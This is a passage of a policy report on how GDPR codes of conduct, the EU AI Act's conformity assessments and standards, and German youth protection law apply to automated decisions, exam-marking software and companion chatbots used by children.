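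The ruling extends Article 22 to more people but gives them the same individual rights as before. It gives no one a new right to compare thousands of scores, so it does little to address hidden discrimination. It also introduces another vague term, "draw strongly". An industry code could specify how often a lender or recruiter must depart from a score before they no longer "draw strongly" on it, although the courts would make the final decision.

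### A code for Italian job agencies

At least one approved code now covers automated decisions. The EDPB's public register, *Codes of conduct*, had 39 entries in August 2026, some of which were accreditation rules for monitoring bodies. Many of the codes deal with other matters, such as cloud services or medical records. The German credit agencies also have a code, but according to the register it concerns how long they keep personal data.

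The exception is Assolavoro's *Codice di condotta per il settore delle APL* (2024), written by an Italian association whose members earn about 85% of the country's temporary agency work revenue. The national data protection authority approved the code and accredited its monitoring body in January 2024 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Approvazione del codice di condotta per il settore delle Agenzie*, 2024). Before an agency fully automates decisions about candidates, it must carry out an impact assessment. It must also tell candidates how the system works and what periodic checks it makes for accuracy, errors and compliance with the ban on discrimination.

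This is close to the hypothetical code for ranking applicants, but weaker, because it neither requires outside evaluators to test the software for discrimination nor sets a measure of fairness. The rules also cover only final decisions made without human intervention. The authority approved that wording five weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, under which an agency whose clients rely strongly on its rankings may have duties under Article 22 that the code does not describe.

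The monitoring arrangements are stronger. The three members of the monitoring body come from outside the association. The association appoints one, an organisation representing job seekers appoints another, and a joint body for vocational training appoints the third. They serve for at most five years and cannot be reappointed. Each year the body must audit 20% of the agencies that have signed the code, whereas German youth protection law still does not require the KJM to carry out regular checks. The supervised companies pay for the monitoring, as in the German system. The heaviest sanction is exclusion from the code.

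Italy's experience gives little support to the argument that codes are quick. Assolavoro opened its public consultation in November 2020, more than three years before the approval. The German states took only a little longer to get their youth protection reform from first draft to a treaty in force. Amendments to the code may go faster, but they also need the authority's approval.

Codes for single industries also fit some products badly. Italy has separate codes for credit assessment systems and for commercial information. In a July decision, Garante Privacy (2026) described software from the company Major 1 that combines scores from both fields into one rating of a person's reliability. Dreyer and Schulz had also considered a code for all industries. Such a code would suit this product better, but companies with different customers and interests would first have to agree on it.

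## Standards, self-assessment and certification under the EU AI Act

Companies can choose whether to sign a GDPR code, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires them to check certain AI systems before selling them. Companies do most of this checking themselves. Dreyer (2025) examined this arrangement for Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, a German children's charity, in *The AI Act, its Relation to Children’s Rights in Digital Environments*. He wanted to know where the Act protects children's rights and how children's organisations could influence the way companies and authorities apply it.

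### How a provider checks its own system

The Act takes its method from EU product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a lift or a machine is safe before putting it on the market. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

The provider first classifies its system. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs a safety check, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. Those purposes include marking exams, selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum applications. A provider may still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares an assessment that a person will make. Dreyer expects many classifications to remain uncertain because these exceptions are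 vague.

A high-risk system must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The core of the process is risk management under Article 9, which continues for as long as the system is in use:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It takes measures against them.
3. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

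The last step before sale is the conformity assessment. In the internal version, the provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements and that its technical documentation shows compliance. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. In the external version, an independent organisation authorised by the state, called a notified body, examines the system. Some German lawyers call this an "Algorithm TÜV", after the organisations that inspect cars.

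Annex III covers eight areas. For seven of them, including education, employment and migration, Article 43 requires only an internal check by the provider. In the eighth, biometrics, most providers can also assess their own systems. AI in regulated products follows the procedure that the product law already prescribes.

The difference has a practical reason, since industries such as machinery and medical devices, as Dreyer notes, have long experience of documentation and outside certification, while many of the uses in Annex III had no comparable rules. It would have been hard, for example, to find an experienced certifier for exam software. The Commission can later extend external assessment to these areas, and must consider how well the internal checks reduce risks when it decides. Until then, outside control comes mainly after the sale, when national market surveillance authorities can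 fine a provider or withdraw its system.

This is a weaker form of co-regulation than German youth protection, because under the internal check the provider judges its own product, while an FSM committee is at least separate from the company it judges. In *Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz und Künstliche Intelligenz*, a legal report for the KJM, Ukrow (2023) called conformity assessment an entry into co-regulation, but an "under-complex" one compared with other EU laws.

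### What standards, guidelines and codes add

The Act leaves it to other documents to specify details such as how accurate an exam-marking program has to be, or when a risk to a child's rights is acceptable.

Harmonised standards matter most. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. If no standard exists, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications", but a later standard takes precedence.

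The Commission also writes guidelines, including examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Voluntary codes of conduct can extend some of the Act's ideas to systems outside the high-risk category. Dreyer suggests one such code, a "Code for Age Appropriate AI", with a label for companies that follow it. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Dreyer reports concerns that industry had too much influence on its drafting. The code gives companies less protection than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

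The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

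The EU took a little over three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act, and most of the standards are still unfinished after more than three years. This is a discouraging start, given how quickly Dreyer and Schulz expected standards bodies to work, although revising a standard may be quicker than writing the first one.

Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only delayed the problem, because the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. Dreyer worries more that providers will overlook some of its requirements.

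### Why children's rights may count for little

In Dreyer's view, providers already have a legal duty to consider children's rights. The Act aims to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 24 of the Charter makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. A provider that assesses risks to fundamental rights must therefore include children's rights and apply a stricter standard where children are affected.

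Children's rights appear only in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, because negotiators deleted several explicit references or replaced them with broader terms such as "vulnerable groups". Dreyer calls the rights "invisible". A company's engineers could work through every article without noticing that they had to consider children's rights.

Even a provider that knows about the duty may not know how to fulfil it. A toy manufacturer can measure the force at which a part breaks off, but there is no similar way to measure how much exam monitoring is compatible with a pupil's privacy. Manufacturers have not traditionally had to assess how their products affect other people's fundamental rights. Many providers also cannot fully explain how their systems reach a result.

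Standards bodies could help, but their expertise is mostly technical. Dreyer cites scholars, including Smuha and colleagues and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who doubt whether these bodies know enough about fundamental rights, or have enough democratic legitimacy, to decide these questions. He adds that civil society groups can reach CEN and CENELEC committees only through three organisations, which represent consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. None of the three focuses mainly on children's rights.

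There is still a good case for standards, because without them every provider invents its own test and the authorities have no common benchmark. Small companies are also unlikely to employ a specialist in children's rights. Dreyer considers it essential to specify the Act further, and he wants children's organisations to help write the standards.

Standards seem well suited to questions of method, such as which groups of children to test a system on, whom to consult and what records to keep. They are less suited to deciding how much harm is acceptable. For example, a standard could require the maker of exam software to report error rates separately for pupils with dyslexia, but a legislature or public authority should decide whether the software may wrongly fail 2% more of them than of other pupils. This division matters because, under the presumption of conformity, a lenient threshold in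 a standard would protect every provider that followed it.

Dreyer's worry was a forecast, since no finished standard existed for him to examine. To prevent it from coming true, he sets children's organisations five goals:

1. Make providers aware that their risk assessments must include children's rights.
2. Put child-specific content into technical standards, guidelines and the Commission's additional legal acts.
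3. Develop methods for assessing risks to children's rights.
4. Persuade supervisory authorities to consider these rights, for example by setting up specialised units.
5. Create forums in which to work for changes to the Act itself.

The second and third goals could have the widest effect, since one standard or method can guide many providers. Dreyer wants a common framework to explain what the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires, what providers should assume about children's abilities at different ages, and whether some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. He also suggests that every risk assessment contain a separate chapter on children's rights. This would be an easy improvement, because an inspector could see immediately whether a provider had considered the subject, though not whether it had done so well.

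Better standards could not correct the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the existing eight areas, so adding a new area requires legislation. Dreyer mentions conversational assistants for people in distress as a risk that the current categories do not adequately cover.

### Exam-marking software

Dreyer returned to the subject in "Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke", an article for media educators in GMK's *Aufwachsen mit KI* (2026). He examines six kinds of AI that children encounter. Learning and assessment software faces the strictest rules, and companion apps face some of the weakest.

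Suppose a company sells a program that marks essays in a school-leaving exam. Annex III lists this use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The company might claim an exception on the grounds that the program only prepares the mark and a teacher confirms it. Dreyer would interpret this exception narrowly, since the program affects minors and can influence the result.

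Under Article 9, the company has to look for foreseeable risks. It might find that the program undervalues essays by pupils whose first language is not German. It would correct the program, test it again and decide whether the remaining difference was acceptable. Then it would carry out the internal check and declare that the program complied with the Act, without having to submit it to a notified body.

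The school must also have competent staff oversee the program, and a public school must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act bars the program from trying to recognise pupils' emotions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts marks that software awards without a human decision. A pupil who believes that a mark has harmed their rights can ask for an explanation.

These safeguards are substantial, but before the first exam they depend on the company that wants to sell the program and the school that wants to use it. Dreyer recalls that in 2020 the grading algorithm of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, systematically gave lower grades to pupils from disadvantaged areas. A provider that checked only average accuracy could miss such a pattern. An outside assessor might find it more easily, but independence from industry does not guarantee that, since Ofqual is itself a public body. Dreyer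 also points out that the AI Act does not settle whether the provider, the school or the teacher is liable for a wrong mark. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability.

### A companion chatbot

Dreyer's article begins with a 13-year-old boy at a youth centre who talks to a chatbot every afternoon about his loneliness, his fear of school and his anger at his classmates and parents. Suppose he uses a companion app designed to simulate friendship and encourage attachment.

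Companionship is not on the Annex III list, so the company does not need risk management under Article 9 or a conformity assessment of either kind. It must make clear that the boy is talking to an AI. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Such distortion and harm would be difficult to prove when dependence grows slowly. If the app runs on one of the largest AI models, the model's developer must assess the model's risks, but that assessment does not cover the app.

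Other laws do not reliably fill the gap:

- **The Digital Services Act** may not apply, since lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot that produces its own answers, instead of passing on other people's content, is an online platform. According to Dreyer, the Commission believes it can apply the Act to ChatGPT only because ChatGPT also searches the web.
- **The GDPR** generally requires parental consent before a company processes the data of a child under 16 in this way. It protects the boy's data, but does not deal with emotional dependence.
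- **The JMStV** covers the chatbot's answers if the law treats them as the company's own content. Since December 2025 an age rating can also take account of risks to "personal integrity". No supervisory decision has yet clarified whether a simulated friendship can be such a risk.

The AI Act assigns duties according to a system's intended purpose, and the legislator did not list companionship as high-risk. A program that marks exam essays therefore needs extensive documentation before it is used, whereas a companion app can reach a child with hardly any prior check. In Florida, a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot killed himself in February 2024. The company settled with his family in January 2026. The settlement does not establish what caused his death, but the case makes it hard for providers of similar apps to call the risk unforeseeable.

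### Dreyer's remedies

Dreyer's first proposal is to name AI systems in the JMStV, especially chatbots and companion apps that children can use. This would make clear that their providers are responsible for youth protection and allow the providers to take part in regulated self-regulation. An FSM committee could then assess the boy's app, but it would have to test how the app behaves over weeks of conversation, for instance when a child says goodbye or mentions self-harm.

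In his GMK article, Dreyer writes that Ukrow demands this change in his report. Ukrow is more cautious and describes it as "to be considered". The two lawyers agree that regulated self-regulation could be useful for AI, and Ukrow thinks the JMStV's rules could become a model. But Ukrow relies more on supervision. He suggests that anyone who markets or operates an AI system in Germany should appoint a youth protection officer, who would be involved in its development and training. This would be useful because someone in the company would have to think about children before the product was finished. He also recommends making the KJM a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, which would give it much stronger powers of investigation. The KJM commissioned the report, so it had an interest in that recommendation.

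European law may be a bigger obstacle to the JMStV proposal than a lack of political will. Dreyer wrote in his report for Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk that the AI Act largely prevents Germany from making its own AI rules. A recital in the Act leaves national youth protection law untouched only if that law is not specific to AI systems and pursues other legitimate aims. A clause that named AI systems could therefore be easier to challenge than one covering any service that converses with children, whatever its technology. Ukrow was more optimistic about the states' powers, but he wrote in December 2023, before the Act's text was final. Providers based elsewhere in the EU could also resist enforcement, as Cyprus-based pornography sites successfully did before a Düsseldorf court in 2025.

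In September 2026 the German states' broadcasting commission adopted a draft treaty on digital media, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026). taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states want to use it to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. In late November the industry association Bitkom (2026) still described the treaty as a plan. Rules for AI providers in a general media treaty would not by themselves bring companion apps into the JMStV's system of recognised bodies.

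Dreyer's second proposal is a compulsory child rights impact assessment before a company launches any AI system that children can use. He compares it to testing toys for small parts and medicines for side effects in children. The proposal would close the gap in the boy's case because the duty would depend on who can use a system rather than on its official purpose. The company would have to examine emotional dependence even though Annex III does not list companionship.

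A public authority decides whether to approve a medicine, but Dreyer does not say who would review the impact assessment. If the provider both wrote and approved it, it would have the same weakness as the internal check. Requiring an outside review of every chatbot that children can use would be expensive, since they can use almost all of them. It would be more practical to require one only for systems that simulate relationships or that many children use. A recognised self-regulatory body could carry out the review under the KJM's supervision.

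His third proposal, on enforcement, is to make the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act more binding. The guidelines, which have no legal force, recommend that platforms make accounts private by default and limit endless scrolling, autoplay and rewards for daily use. Dreyer also hopes that the planned Digital Fairness Act will restrict manipulative design aimed at minors in all digital services. Firmer guidelines would help most with social media, which the Digital Services Act clearly covers, but would do little for the boy with the companion app unless the EU also settled whether that Act covers chatbots.

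The draft EU Kids Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, may make that question less important. It would extend beyond the Digital Services Act to services such as online games, according to the key points on youth protection that Germany's federal government adopted in October (Bundesregierung, 2026). If the final law covers companion apps, it could impose duties on their providers throughout the EU, which the German states would struggle to do alone.
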